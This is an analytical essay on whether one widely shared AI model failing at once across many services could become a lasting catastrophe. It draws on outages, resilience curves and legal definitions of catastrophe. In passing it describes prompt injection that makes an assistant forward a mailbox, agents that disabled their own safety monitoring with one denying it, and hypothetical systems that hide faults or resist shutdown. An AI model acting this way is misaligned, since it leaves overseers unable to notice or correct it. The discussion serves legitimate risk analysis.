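# Whether simultaneous failure of a widely deployed AI model could reach catastrophic scale

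## One AI model in many services, and the ways it can fail

A simultaneous failure of an AI model occurs when many products and services that run on it fail in the same period from one cause. This can happen because a few companies supply the general-purpose models (which can write, translate, answer questions, program and more) behind a very large number of applications, from customer-service chatbots to software that drafts hospital letters. The severity of such a failure depends on how much essential work stops and how quickly people can fix the model, replace it or manage without it.

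### How one model reaches many services

An AI model is a file of numbers. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an expert review that governments initiated at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, explains how developers produce these numbers. They build a network of simple processing units, feed it enormous quantities of text, images or sound, and let an algorithm adjust the strength of the connections between units whenever the network makes a mistake. These strengths are the model's weights, and a general-purpose model has billions or trillions of them. When training ends, the weights stay fixed until the developer releases a new version, so everyone who uses the same version gets answers computed from the same weights.

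Training starts with pre-training, which uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months and produces a base model with broad knowledge that is not specialised for any particular job. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on narrower material. A medical supplier might fine-tune a general model on a large collection of X-ray images without paying for pre-training again. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few organisations try, and the rest build on the models those few have made.

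Most companies that build on a leading model never hold a copy of it. Their software sends requests over the internet, through a connection called an API (application programming interface), to a provider that runs the model on its chips and returns the answers. Each use of a model inside a particular product, organisation or service is a deployment. A pharmacy's advice line, a bank's complaints desk and a school's marking tool may look unrelated and still be three deployments of one model. Some developers instead publish their models' weights, which anyone with suitable computers can download to run a private copy.

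According to Bengio and colleagues, a small number of models, mostly from the United States and China, underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, which together affect billions of users. A fault in one model can therefore spread to every application that depends on it, across several sectors at once. The first edition of the review, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had already warned of such single points of failure and noted how little research there was on predicting or mitigating them. The warning is based on how widely people use these models, which does not show how far services depend on them, that is, the degree to which a service would stop or become unsafe without the model. An outage would be a minor inconvenience for a hospital that uses a model to tidy its letters, but a hospital that has come to need one for deciding which patients to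 see first may be unable to do so safely.

How far a fault spreads also depends on whether it is in the model itself or in the software around it. In March and April 2026, the AI company Anthropic made three changes that worsened the performance of its coding assistant, Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the faults affected that tool and two related products but not the API, so companies that called the model directly should not have been affected.

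Faults in the machines that run the weights can affect more services. Anthropic serves its Claude models from three kinds of chip, supplied by Amazon, Nvidia and Google, under what it calls "strict equivalence standards". InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three bugs that degraded the models' answers in August and September 2025. A routing error affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in its worst hour, and a misconfiguration of the Google chips corrupted the output of three models for several days. Anthropic's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the chat application, the API and the coding tool among the products affected. Although the bugs affected many products at once, most requests still went through normally, probably in part because the bugs did not affect all the hardware alike.

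A fault in the weights has the widest reach because every copy has it, on every kind of chip, including copies that people downloaded long ago. Models fine-tuned from the faulty one can also inherit it. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026), a paper on tracing the parentage of models, cites evidence that hostile inputs designed against a base model work better on its fine-tuned descendants than inputs designed against unrelated models do. On Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, developers don't have to name a model's parent, and no mechanism verifies the parent they name. An organisation may therefore not know which base model it relies on.

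Counts from the same platform suggest that some models inherit weaknesses from others, but that this is uncommon. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 16,977 models flagged as vulnerable and found that 136 of them had served as the base for 419 further models. Of the 3,765 flagged models that named a parent, only 57 had a parent that was also flagged, and even those 57 may not have inherited the weakness through the weights. The true numbers are probably higher, because developers don't have to name a parent.

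### Four kinds of failure

The simplest failure is that the model stops working, as when a clinic's appointment assistant shows an error message and the receptionist picks up the phone instead. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, the Claude API, and Claude Code* (2026) records an incident on 13 November 2026 that disrupted the company's chat application, its API and two of its work tools together. Outages like this are common, but it is unusual for several providers to go down at once, as Walker (2026) observed in *Widespread AI outage underway*. On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, the chatbots of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were all out of service. These products run on different models, so a shared cause would have to lie outside the models, perhaps in a common supplier. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that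 the providers have identified no shared cause, and coincidence remains possible.

A model can also keep answering, but visibly badly. A translation tool might start dropping sentences, for example, and its user could see that something was wrong. In the Claude Code case, a bug repeatedly discarded the assistant's record of its earlier reasoning, and users complained that it had become forgetful and repetitive. Even so, the problem took weeks to pin down. The first of the three changes went out on 4 March, and Anthropic began investigating complaints early that month, but it found them hard to tell from the normal variation in user feedback and could not at first reproduce the faults in its tests. The bug had passed human and automated code review. Once Anthropic knew the causes, it fixed them easily by reversing two of the changes and repairing the third, finishing on 20 April.

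A model can also make errors that nobody notices. For example, it might run normally and write as fluently as ever but leave an allergy out of a summary of a patient's notes, and the doctor who reads the summary would have no reason to open the notes. Individual errors like this are familiar; Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. In a simultaneous failure, the same omission would occur in every clinic that uses the model.

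Research on an earlier generation of AI shows how a shared error can escape attention. *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes an audit of nine commercial systems for text, images and speech between 2020 and 2022. In every setting studied, all the available systems misclassified some of the same people, and they failed or succeeded together more often than expected. Kathleen Creel, a professor at Northeastern University, pointed out that suppliers may not know this, because seeing it requires comparing their systems with others. The audited systems were separate products and much weaker than today's models, so the audit is evidence of how shared errors stay hidden but tells us little about how common they are now.

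Finally, an attacker may exploit a weakness that all copies share. In a prompt injection attack, for example, an office assistant might open an email that contains hidden instructions, obey them and forward the user's mailbox to a stranger. The same email may well work in the thousands of other offices that run the same model. Prompt injection is particularly difficult to defend against because the hostile text arrives through websites, messages and databases that neither the developer nor the user controls.

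Different models can also share such weaknesses. One reason is distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, measure how far models share weaknesses by finding the smallest number of distinct attacks that together defeat a chosen share of a group of models, then dividing it by the size of the group. For example, with 20 models and a chosen share of 85%, the attacks must defeat 17 models. If one attack defeats all 17, the score is 1/20, or 0.05. If each of the 17 needs its own attack, the score is 17/20, or 0.85.

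Researchers trained 20 small image classifiers on labels from one "teacher" model. The number of attacks needed for 85% coverage fell substantially, but each individual classifier was about as hard to fool as before, so testing models one at a time would have missed the change. Groups of language models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with published weights, and from a version of Claude also scored lower on this measure than their parent groups. The method assumes an attacker who can inspect the models' internals, which is realistic for models with published weights but much less so for a model behind an API.

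### Two arguments about the scale of the harm

All of these failures can occur in a goal-less model, meaning one with no aim that lasts beyond its current task. Such a model has no reason to hide a fault or resist being switched off, so its failures should be easier to correct.

The question here covers only failures in which the AI has no intent of its own, though a person attacking it may. This excludes what Bengio and colleagues discuss as loss of control, in which a system with its own goals might give false information, conceal its actions or resist shutdown. Some present systems may not fit this restriction neatly, since models have disabled simulated oversight mechanisms in laboratory settings.

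The argument that even a model without goals could cause a catastrophe, meaning lasting harm on a global scale, has five steps.

1. Critical services depend on one model. A critical service is one whose loss for hours or days costs lives, such as power, water, hospitals or emergency calls. Over time many of these services, in many countries, come to need the same model in order to run safely.
2. One fault hits them together. An outage, a bad update, a hidden error or an attack reaches all the deployments in the same period, so that services which would normally help one another are in trouble at the same time.
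3. The backups fail too. A backup is whatever should do the work when the model fails, whether another model, an older version, ordinary software or people. It may contain the same fault, or be too small for the load, or depend on staff who have not done the job by hand for years.
4. Repair is slow because its tools need the model. Engineers who use the model to search records, write code and test corrections lose part of their means of ending the failure when the failure begins.
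5. The loss meanwhile becomes permanent. People die, equipment breaks and institutions collapse while the services are down, and restoring the model does not bring them back.

The conclusion depends on all five steps. They are easiest to picture for a model that stops working, but a hidden error could follow the same course, with damage building up before anyone notices the error.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) uses the term "single-model systemic risk" for the opening steps, where one model underpins hundreds of applications and its failure disrupts them at the same time. The idea of systemic risk comes from finance, where the failure of one bank can bring down others. The paper identifies four features of it from the literature: the scale of the damage, harm to a whole system beyond the sum of individual losses, possible irreversibility,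 and connections so complex that failures cascade in ways nobody can fully predict. Its example of a single-model failure is much milder than the fifth step above. A leading language model gives systematically biased answers, which distort hiring, lending and content moderation together.

According to the recoverability argument, a simultaneous failure could do great damage, but the damage would end. A model without goals would not try to stop people from switching it off, so once they found the fault, they could return to older methods and replace the model with a corrected or different one. The harm could grow only until recovery was complete, and society would then rebuild as it has after other disasters.

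## What separates a large disruption from a lasting catastrophe

Both arguments are consistent with a simultaneous failure doing great damage, but they differ on whether the world would recover. Definitions of catastrophe also differ in how they treat recovery, so the same outage can be a catastrophe under one definition and an ordinary accident under another.

### Definitions of catastrophe

The best-known thresholds for a global catastrophe come from Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. They loosely define a global catastrophic risk as one that could seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. A disaster that kills 10,000 people or costs $10 billion does not qualify, while one that kills 10 million or costs $10 trillion does, even if some region escapes unharmed. They deliberately leave the range in between vague. Baum (2009), in *Review of Global Catastrophic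 Risks*, treats the upper figures as a rough minimum, so a disaster with two million deaths, which Bostrom and Cirkovic leave unclassified, would fall short.

Neither version requires the harm to last. Bostrom and Cirkovic's list of past global catastrophes includes the Spanish flu and the two world wars, after which populations and economies grew again. They treat permanence separately, under existential risk, which threatens human extinction or a permanent and drastic fall in the quality of life. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord similarly defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction and any collapse of civilisation from which people could never rebuild. A collapse would not count if people did rebuild, even centuries later, however many it had killed.

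Legal definitions set much lower thresholds but restrict the causes. California enacted SB 53, a law on the developers of the most advanced AI models, in September 2025. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in one of three kinds of conduct:

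- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A model that stops working does none of these things. If every hospital in California lost the same model and 500 patients died, the deaths would be ten times the law's threshold, but the event would still fall outside the definition. Hidden errors would probably fall outside it too, because a mistaken drug dose is not murder. An attack on a shared weakness fits better, since hijacked models might break into computer networks without human supervision. The law's opening findings mention catastrophic risks from "malfunctions", but the examples are hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

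The European Union's AI Act defines "systemic risk" without a numerical threshold for harm. Under *Article 3*, the risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and able to spread at scale through the products built on them. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or their effects on health, safety or society. *Recital 110*, an explanatory passage in the law, gives major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors as examples.

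A simultaneous failure seems to fit those examples, but it may not meet the first condition. Any widely used software can crash, so a developer could argue that an outage has nothing to do with advanced capabilities. A regulator could reply that hospitals and power companies would come to need the model only because it was so capable. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, leaves this question open. Signatories must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Simultaneous failure is not among them, but signatories must also look for other risks, including those to critical infrastructure.

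| Definition | What it takes | Must the harm last? | Could a plain outage qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe, in Bostrom and Cirkovic | Clearly met at 10 million deaths or $10 trillion | No | Yes, if large enough |
| Existential catastrophe, in Ord | Destruction of humanity's long-term potential | Yes, for ever | Only if people could never rebuild |
| Catastrophic risk, in SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | No | No |
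| Systemic risk, in the EU AI Act | Significant impact that can spread at scale | No | Arguable |
| Lasting catastrophe, in the five-step argument | Global harm without recovery for decades | Yes, for decades at least | Yes, if all five steps hold |

Suppose an outage led to ten million deaths in one winter, and the affected countries returned to their earlier condition within ten years. Bostrom and Cirkovic would call this a global catastrophe, but it would not be an existential or lasting one, and it would not count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53. The recoverability argument is compatible with such an event because it allows for very large losses as long as they end.

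### The recovery curve

A failure's size, duration and reversibility are easy to confuse. Size is how much people lose, duration is how long they go without it, and reversibility is whether the earlier condition can return. A blackout can cover a whole country but end within an hour, roadworks can slow a single street for a year, and a fire can destroy the only copy of a village's records in an evening.

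Engineers who study earthquakes and power cuts describe a failure with a curve. Let Q(t) be the share of normal service available at time t, so that Q is 1 on an ordinary day and 0 when nothing works. If the failure starts at time t₀ and full service returns at t₁, the total loss is the area between the curve and the line at 1:

L = ∫ [1 − Q(t)] dt, taken from t₀ to t₁

*Quantitative evaluation of consecutive resilience cycles in stock market performance* (2019) gives the formula, with service measured in per cent, and credits it to Bruneau and colleagues (2003). With time in days, L is measured in service-days, where one service-day is the complete loss of the service for a day. If a bus network drops to 40% of its timetable and recovers at a constant rate over ten days, the lost service forms a triangle with an area of ½ × 0.6 × 10 = 3 service-days, the same as a complete shutdown for three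 days.

Recovery rarely begins immediately. If the buses stay at 40% for five days while engineers look for the fault, and then take ten days to recover, the loss doubles to 0.6 × 5 + 3 = 6 service-days. *Unraveling Fundamental Properties of Power System Resilience Curves using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2023) criticises the triangle as too simple for such reasons and describes a trapezoid that includes the period before recovery. That period matters a great deal for AI models because their faults can take weeks to diagnose, as happened in the Claude Code case.

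The area, which measures total lost service, can be the same for a deep, short failure and a shallow, long one. *Do we practice what we preach?* (2024) notes that it combines how well a system absorbs a shock with how fast it recovers. A town that loses all its water for two days and a town that loses a tenth of its supply for twenty days both lose two service-days. The second town can stop watering its parks and ask residents to take shorter showers, and probably nobody is in danger. In the first town, the hospital cannot run its dialysis machines and the fire brigade has no hydrants.

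The second town could also be worse off. If the first town's hospital keeps three days' water in a tank, its dialysis patients may be unharmed. If the second town's shortage falls entirely on the same tenth of households, those families have no water for twenty days. Q averages over everyone, so it doesn't capture these differences.

One remedy is to set separate limits on depth and time. *Network resilience* (2020), a review of such measures, describes one based on the probability that the initial loss stays below an acceptable maximum and that full recovery comes within an acceptable time. With limits of a 50% loss and thirty days, the town that lost a tenth of its water would pass and the town that lost all of it would fail. For a critical service, the time limit would depend on its reserve time, which is how long it can run on stocks, generators and manual work.

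Permanent loss causes a different problem, because the formula assumes that full service returns at some time t₁. If a service never recovers beyond 99%, it loses one more service-day every hundred days. After 200 days it has lost as much as in a complete two-day shutdown, and after ten years it has lost more than 36 service-days. The total therefore depends on how long the loss is measured.

Another common measure divides the area under the actual curve by the area expected without the failure, giving a score between 0 and 1. *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment* (2026) uses both this ratio and the loss area. A two-day shutdown scores 0.71 over a week and about 0.995 over a year. A permanent loss of 1% scores 0.99 over any period, so it looks much milder than the shutdown when measured over a week but worse when measured over a year.

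Reversibility therefore needs its own measure, the level at which the curve settles. *Causal resilience curves* (2023), a study of disruptions to underground railways, lists this "degree of recovery" separately from the depth, duration and area of the loss and the speed of repair. But the curve measures only the service. If an ambulance dispatch system returns to normal after a day, the curve returns to its original level, whether or not anyone died while waiting.

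### The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024

The largest recent example of one fault stopping many organisations at once was caused by a software update, not an AI model. On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its program that runs deep inside Windows and watches for intruders. Computers that installed the update crashed and could not restart normally. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines were affected, less than 1% of all computers running Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not fix the machines that had already crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand, one at a time.

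When machines are repaired one by one, the order of repair can change the total loss of service. *Distribution Systems Hardening against Natural Disasters* (2017), a paper on electricity networks, describes the area between full service and the recovery curve as "aggregate harm". It shows that minimising this area is equivalent to minimising the sum of each part's restoration time multiplied by its share of the service. Suppose an emergency call desk provides 90% of the service that matters and an office computer provides 10%. If a technician fixes the call desk on day one and the office computer on day five, the loss is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 service-days. In the opposite order, the same work leaves a loss of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.6 service-days.

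The depth of the CrowdStrike failure depends on what Q measures. Q stayed above 0.99 if it is the share of the world's Windows computers in working order, but fell much further if it is the share of Delta Air Lines' normal flights that operated. Delta cancelled more than 7,000 flights in five days. Assuming a round figure of 5,000 flights on a normal day, that is 7,000 of 25,000, or 28%, a loss of 1.4 service-days before counting delays. Delta attributed much of the trouble to its crew-assignment software, which could not keep up with the backlog of changes, so restoring the computers was not enough to restore the flights.

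The effects on hospitals varied even more. According to the American Hospital Association's same-day notice, *CrowdStrike technology outage causing global disruption across industries* (2024), some hospitals had little or no trouble, while others delayed or cancelled procedures or sent patients elsewhere. Some were also affected indirectly because local emergency call centres were down. Affected hospitals switched to their procedures for computer failures while staff restored systems by hand.

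Researchers at the University of California San Diego later measured the disruption. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates*, they probed hospitals' internet-facing systems at regular intervals, including those used to exchange patient records, and looked for services that had stopped responding. DHInsights, a health technology publication, reports that they detected disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 hospitals with available data, or 34%. They counted 1,098 service outages, more than a fifth of them in services that patients use directly. Most services were back within six hours, and a small share took more than two days.

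The method is good at showing when services failed, but weaker at showing why they failed or what harm resulted. A probe can detect that a service went silent that morning but not the reason, so some of the outages may have had other causes. Probes also miss hospital computers that cannot be reached from the internet, such as those on the wards. Most importantly, the researchers counted services rather than patients, so their count does not show how many people were harmed.

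DHInsights puts the financial toll at $5 billion to $10 billion for the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, and at close to $2 billion for health care. Bostrom and Cirkovic consider $10 billion in losses too small for a global catastrophe, and the estimate reaches that figure only at the top of its range, although losses elsewhere would add to it. The estimate is well above the $1 billion threshold in SB 53, but lost business is not necessarily property damage, and a crash is not one of the three kinds of conduct the law lists. The failure was widespread but mostly short and almost entirely reversible. It is good evidence that one bad update can stop airlines and hospitals on the same morning, but weak evidence about a lasting catastrophe, because the repair method was known within hours and people could carry it out without the failed software.

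### Two hard cases

Suppose that many countries use one model to decide which emergency calls get an ambulance first. One day it fails, 5,000 people die, and engineers restore it by the next morning. At most one service-day is lost, and Q returns to 1. The harm to the dead and their families is permanent, but dispatch works again, hospitals function, and society can return to its earlier condition. The death toll is below Bostrom and Cirkovic's lower figure of 10,000. The recoverability argument allows for terrible disasters of this kind.

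At 5,000 deaths a day, the failure would have to last 2,000 days, about five and a half years, to reach the ten million deaths of a global catastrophe. Dispatchers would very likely return to an older method before then. A shorter failure could kill that many people only if many more critical services failed together, raising the daily toll far above 5,000, or if deaths continued after the model was running again.

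Suppose a small country uses a model to update its land register. For months the model assigns some plots to the wrong owners, and the errors spread into every copy of the register. Once officials notice, they switch the model off and the office goes on working at normal speed. Nobody has died and the recovery curve hardly moves, but the loss is permanent because nobody can reconstruct who owned some of the land.

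Under the EU's AI Act, a provider of a high-risk AI system must report a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure to the authorities as a serious incident. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts the loss or corruption of essential records as irreversible if nobody can reliably restore them. It also includes damage that takes years to undo, such as the loss of an electricity substation with a years-long wait for a replacement, so "irreversible" is weaker here than in Ord. If the land register counted as critical infrastructure and the disruption as serious, the provider would have two days to report it. The limit for the 5,000 deaths would normally be ten days, provided the dispatch system did not also cause an irreversible disruption. The deadlines are probably a poor guide to which event is worse, but they treat reversibility separately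 from the number of victims.

Neither case is a lasting catastrophe, because society recovers from the dispatch outage and the damage to land registers is confined to one country. If the same faults struck a hundred countries, the day-long dispatch outage would cause many more deaths, but each country could still restore its service the next morning unless the scale of the failure hindered repairs. Corrupted land registers in a hundred countries would be a global loss that switching off the model could not undo.

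## Why a failing model without goals should be easier to correct

A failing model without goals should be easier to correct because it does not work against the people trying to stop it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) compared a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown with the loss of control over a capable AI system that seeks power. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not try to spread, whereas a power-seeking system would undermine the clean-up. Carlsmith wrote that a system that does not seek power can still cause a lot of harm, but it has only the power people gave it and will not fight to keep it. He therefore found it "much harder to see" why people would fail to notice and correct the problem before it became existential. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) makes the same contrast using oil spills.

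Carlsmith's report is about power-seeking systems and covers other systems in only a few sentences. Those sentences contain several separate claims, some better supported than others.

### The argument step by step

A model without goals does not time its failure, hide the fault, copy itself or resist shutdown. People can therefore switch it off, restore an earlier version and learn from the failure.

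A fault in a model without goals should appear when something triggers it, such as a new version or an unusual input, whereas a system with its own goals might wait until recovery was impossible. Faults in a model without goals should therefore often appear early, giving people warning while few services depend on it. But an emergency can also trigger a fault. An ice storm produces thousands of calls unlike anything in an emergency dispatch model's training, so the model may be most likely to fail when people need it most.

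A model without goals also would not deliberately behave well in tests and badly afterwards, so engineers who recreate the conditions of a failure should usually see it again, whereas a deceptive system might pass every test they ran. Being able to reproduce a fault makes it easier to study once someone suspects it, but not easier to notice. Anthropic took weeks to find the Claude Code bug, even though nothing was hiding it.

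A goal-directed system might copy itself to other computers, and people would then have to find every copy. A model without goals runs only where someone has installed it, though that can be many places. A developer can stop serving a model through its own API but cannot shut down the copies that others have downloaded. Harm can also spread without intention, and Carlsmith concedes that pathogens and computer viruses are a closer analogy than contamination. For example, a hostile email could make each AI office assistant forward it to the next office, even though the assistants aimed only to handle their mail.

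The most secure claim is that a model without goals would not resist correction. Its off switch can fail only in the ways any other switch can, and engineers can test it beforehand. A system with goals might disable the switch or persuade the operator not to use it.

Operators can fix a fault by restoring an earlier version of the model if a recent change introduced the fault and the old version still works with the surrounding software. If the fault dates from pre-training, there may be no clean version, and operators need another model or an older method. A single correction to a shared model can reach everyone who uses it. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, makes a similar point about security in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), suggesting that protecting many different systems may partly reduce to updating an AI layer they share.

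Learning matters because failures can recur. Suppose one simultaneous failure happens each year and each has a 1% chance of being unrecoverable. The chance of at least one unrecoverable failure in 50 years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. If people halve the risk after every failure, the total chance stays below 2% however many failures follow. These figures are invented, but they show that a good record of recovery is only limited reassurance unless the risk falls. Learning from failures also can't help if the first one is unrecoverable. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) observes that aviation and nuclear engineering test extensively because their failures can be irreversible, while AI development often follows the habits of consumer software, where a failure is usually an inconvenience.

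### Where "goal-less" stops being clear

A chatbot that answers a question about train times and then stops is easy to correct. Its next conversation starts from the same weights and carries nothing over unless the product stores notes about the user. A model that only writes a business plan for a user is not pursuing a goal of its own, though Carlsmith allows that a text-predicting model might do something like planning while it writes. If a thousand such chatbots started giving bad medical advice on the same day, an operator could turn them off without the chatbots resisting.

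A coding agent that spends a day moving a company's records to a new database is harder to classify. It makes plans, checks its progress and works around obstacles, so it meets Carlsmith's definition of an agentic planner, a system that uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. He adds that a system can be a planner while it has a task and have no objectives between tasks. The coding agent is still goal-less in the sense used here, because its aim ends with the job.

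Even a model with no aim beyond its task may have a reason to avoid shutdown until the task is done. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* retells the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a machine sent to fetch coffee, which has a reason to stay switched on because it can't fetch the coffee otherwise. That reason lasts only as long as the task, about a day for the coding agent, and agents on separate tasks would not normally have a common aim to defend.

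The third case is an agent that goes too far on a routine instruction. In October 2026, OpenAI described two incidents in which its agents treated such instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one agent denied having done so. OpenAI suggested that this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that the incidents happened during internal coding tasks and that the company did not consider them its most severe.

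A model with no lasting aim can still break the "no concealment" condition. It could weaken monitoring that was slowing its job and then falsely deny having done so, which is also how one would expect a system with something to hide to behave. Either way, the people trying to correct a failure lose a means of noticing it. If an update made every copy prone to this, many operators could lose their monitoring in the same week.

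Experts disagree about what counts as a goal. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected the judgements of 272 of them. Some denied that AI has true goals and attributed the harm to human values imprinted on the model. One participant would call any harmful action outside human intention "pursuing a goal". Another counted a subtask as an AI goal when an agent was working through a checklist it had written for a larger human task. By that definition, the coding agent would be goal-directed.

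*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) takes the view that an AI's goals are often hard to establish, but that observers can ascribe some to it from its behaviour. For example, a generative AI tool reportedly produced an offensive slogan for Starbucks in South Korea after someone asked for a phrase to rhyme with an existing one. An observer could say that the tool was pursuing catchiness. The company could withdraw the slogan without deciding whether that was true, although its four-stage approval process reportedly failed to catch the problem before release. Recoverability depends on whether a system chooses when to fail, hides its failures, spreads or resists correction, and people can look for those behaviours without agreeing on what counts as a goal.

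*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental evidence on how far failures look like the pursuit of a goal. The researchers gave models the same tasks many times, usually at least 30, and split the errors into bias, which stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance, which changes. Their "error-incoherence" score is variance divided by total error and ranges from 0 to 1.

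For example, if a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong answer as 0, a model that is wrong on one attempt in ten has an average score of 0.9. Its squared bias is 0.1² = 0.01 and its variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so its total error is 0.10 and its error-incoherence is 0.09 / 0.10 = 0.9. A model that is wrong every time has no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.

On science questions, programming tasks and safety questions, failures became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or acted. Larger models became more consistent on easy questions but tended to become less so on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. The researchers expect the failures of advanced systems to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, but they warn that a badly specified training objective could make consistent errors dominate. They tested models such as Claude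 Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini, which are far behind those of late 2026.

The result supports the idea that many failures have no goal behind them, but it is less reassuring about simultaneous failure. If a model randomly gets a question wrong one time in ten, about ten clinics in a hundred get a wrong answer, and asking again will usually correct it. If the model always gives the same wrong answer, all hundred clinics get it. In the experiments, averaging several answers reduced random error (variance) but left consistent error (bias) unchanged. Wrong answers that reach many deployments at once are therefore likely to come from bias, which doesn't require a goal, since a model without goals could still misread the same unit of measurement every time.

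### When switching off does the damage

The main objection to the recoverability argument is that people can switch the model off, but where they depend on it heavily, doing so is itself the harm. They could correct the failure, but the correction would be too harmful to use. People face this choice when a faulty model is still running and doing work they need, but not in an outage, when the model is already off.

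Switching off a faulty model at once reduces the daily harm only if going without the model does less harm per day than running it. For a shop whose model writes faulty product descriptions, going without it does almost no harm, so the decision is easy.

Suppose instead that a group of hospitals uses a model to calculate drug doses. A fault in the model causes two deaths a day, and engineers need 30 days to correct it, so 60 people will die if the model stays on. If the hospitals switch it off immediately, pharmacists must calculate doses by hand. They are out of practice and cannot keep up, so ten people die on the first day, nine on the second and so on until the pharmacists have caught up, for a total of 55 deaths. The hospitals would do better to leave the model on for ten days while the pharmacists practise, and then switch it off. In that case 20 people die, provided the hospitals can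 spare the pharmacists to practise.

The objection is correct that switching the model off immediately can be a mistake. In this example, waiting for a good enough alternative delays the switch-off by ten days, but the harm still ends. It would continue indefinitely only if no alternative ever became good enough, for instance because the backup had the same fault or nobody was left who could teach the work.

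The people who can withdraw a faulty model may not be the ones it harms. A provider that withdraws a model cuts off the hospitals that need it along with the shops that don't. A company that stops using the model alone may lose customers to competitors that keep it. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Paul Christiano, a researcher on alignment (making AI systems try to do what people want), gave two reasons why people would find it hard to take work back from AI. The first was that they might have no alternative. He asked, "if you're not delegating to your AI then what are you delegating to?" If AI were by far the most efficient way to get things done, opting out could require a very difficult agreement among many people. The second was that AI systems doing most of the world's work could prevent people from reversing the change. A model without goals would still leave people with the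 first problem, but it wouldn't try to stop them from taking the work back.

### Christiano's claim without influence-seeking systems

In a 2019 essay about what failure to align AI might look like, Christiano wrote that as society hands more of its work to machines, it may reach a point where "we could not recover from a correlated automation failure", meaning the failure of many automated systems together. He expected this to happen during a war, a natural disaster, a serious cyberattack or another period of weakness. A local shock would push a few systems into conditions unlike their training, their failures would enlarge the disturbance, and more systems would fail. Frightened people would probably make it worse. He found it hard to see how unaided humans could withstand this without a large and perhaps very expensive effort to depend less on the machines.

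His story also includes systems that seek influence. Training might favour them by accident, because a system that seeks influence has a reason to perform well. They behave well while people can still recover and correct them. Once people can't, these systems have more to gain from holding influence after a catastrophe than from cooperating with existing institutions.

Without influence-seeking systems, nothing would wait for the moment when recovery becomes impossible, and nothing would compete with people for control afterwards. Christiano treated the aftermath as the key difference from normal accidents, because people would be left with powerful influence-seeking systems that they probably could not get rid of. A cascade of failures in a society that struggles to run without its machines would still be a serious danger, and it matches the opening steps of the catastrophe argument, but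 Christiano's essay gives no separate reason to think it would be permanent. One reader complained that the essay did not distinguish recoverable shocks from irrecoverable ones, and asked whether AI would have to control armies or basic infrastructure for recovery to fail.

Another reader doubted that the failure would happen at all, because the systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe and so would have a reason to police one another. The reader compared them to world leaders. The world might already be unable to recover if every leader launched a coup at the same time, but this is unlikely unless they can coordinate and commit to a plan. Someone replied that many military commanders seized power for themselves in China's warlord era without any such pact, and that there is no wave of coups today because most leaders would gain nothing from one.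 The first reader still thought the outcome depended mainly on coordination, which would be difficult for systems about as powerful as companies but fairly easy for systems about as powerful as countries.

World leaders have separate minds, so they would need a common motive or a plan to carry out coups at the same time. Copies of a model without goals need neither, because the same bad update or hostile input can make them fail together. The difficulty of coordinating leaders is therefore no reason to think a simultaneous failure of the copies unlikely. But that failure would be easier to end than the coups, because the copies, unlike the leaders, would not defend what they had taken.

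### How much weight to put on correction

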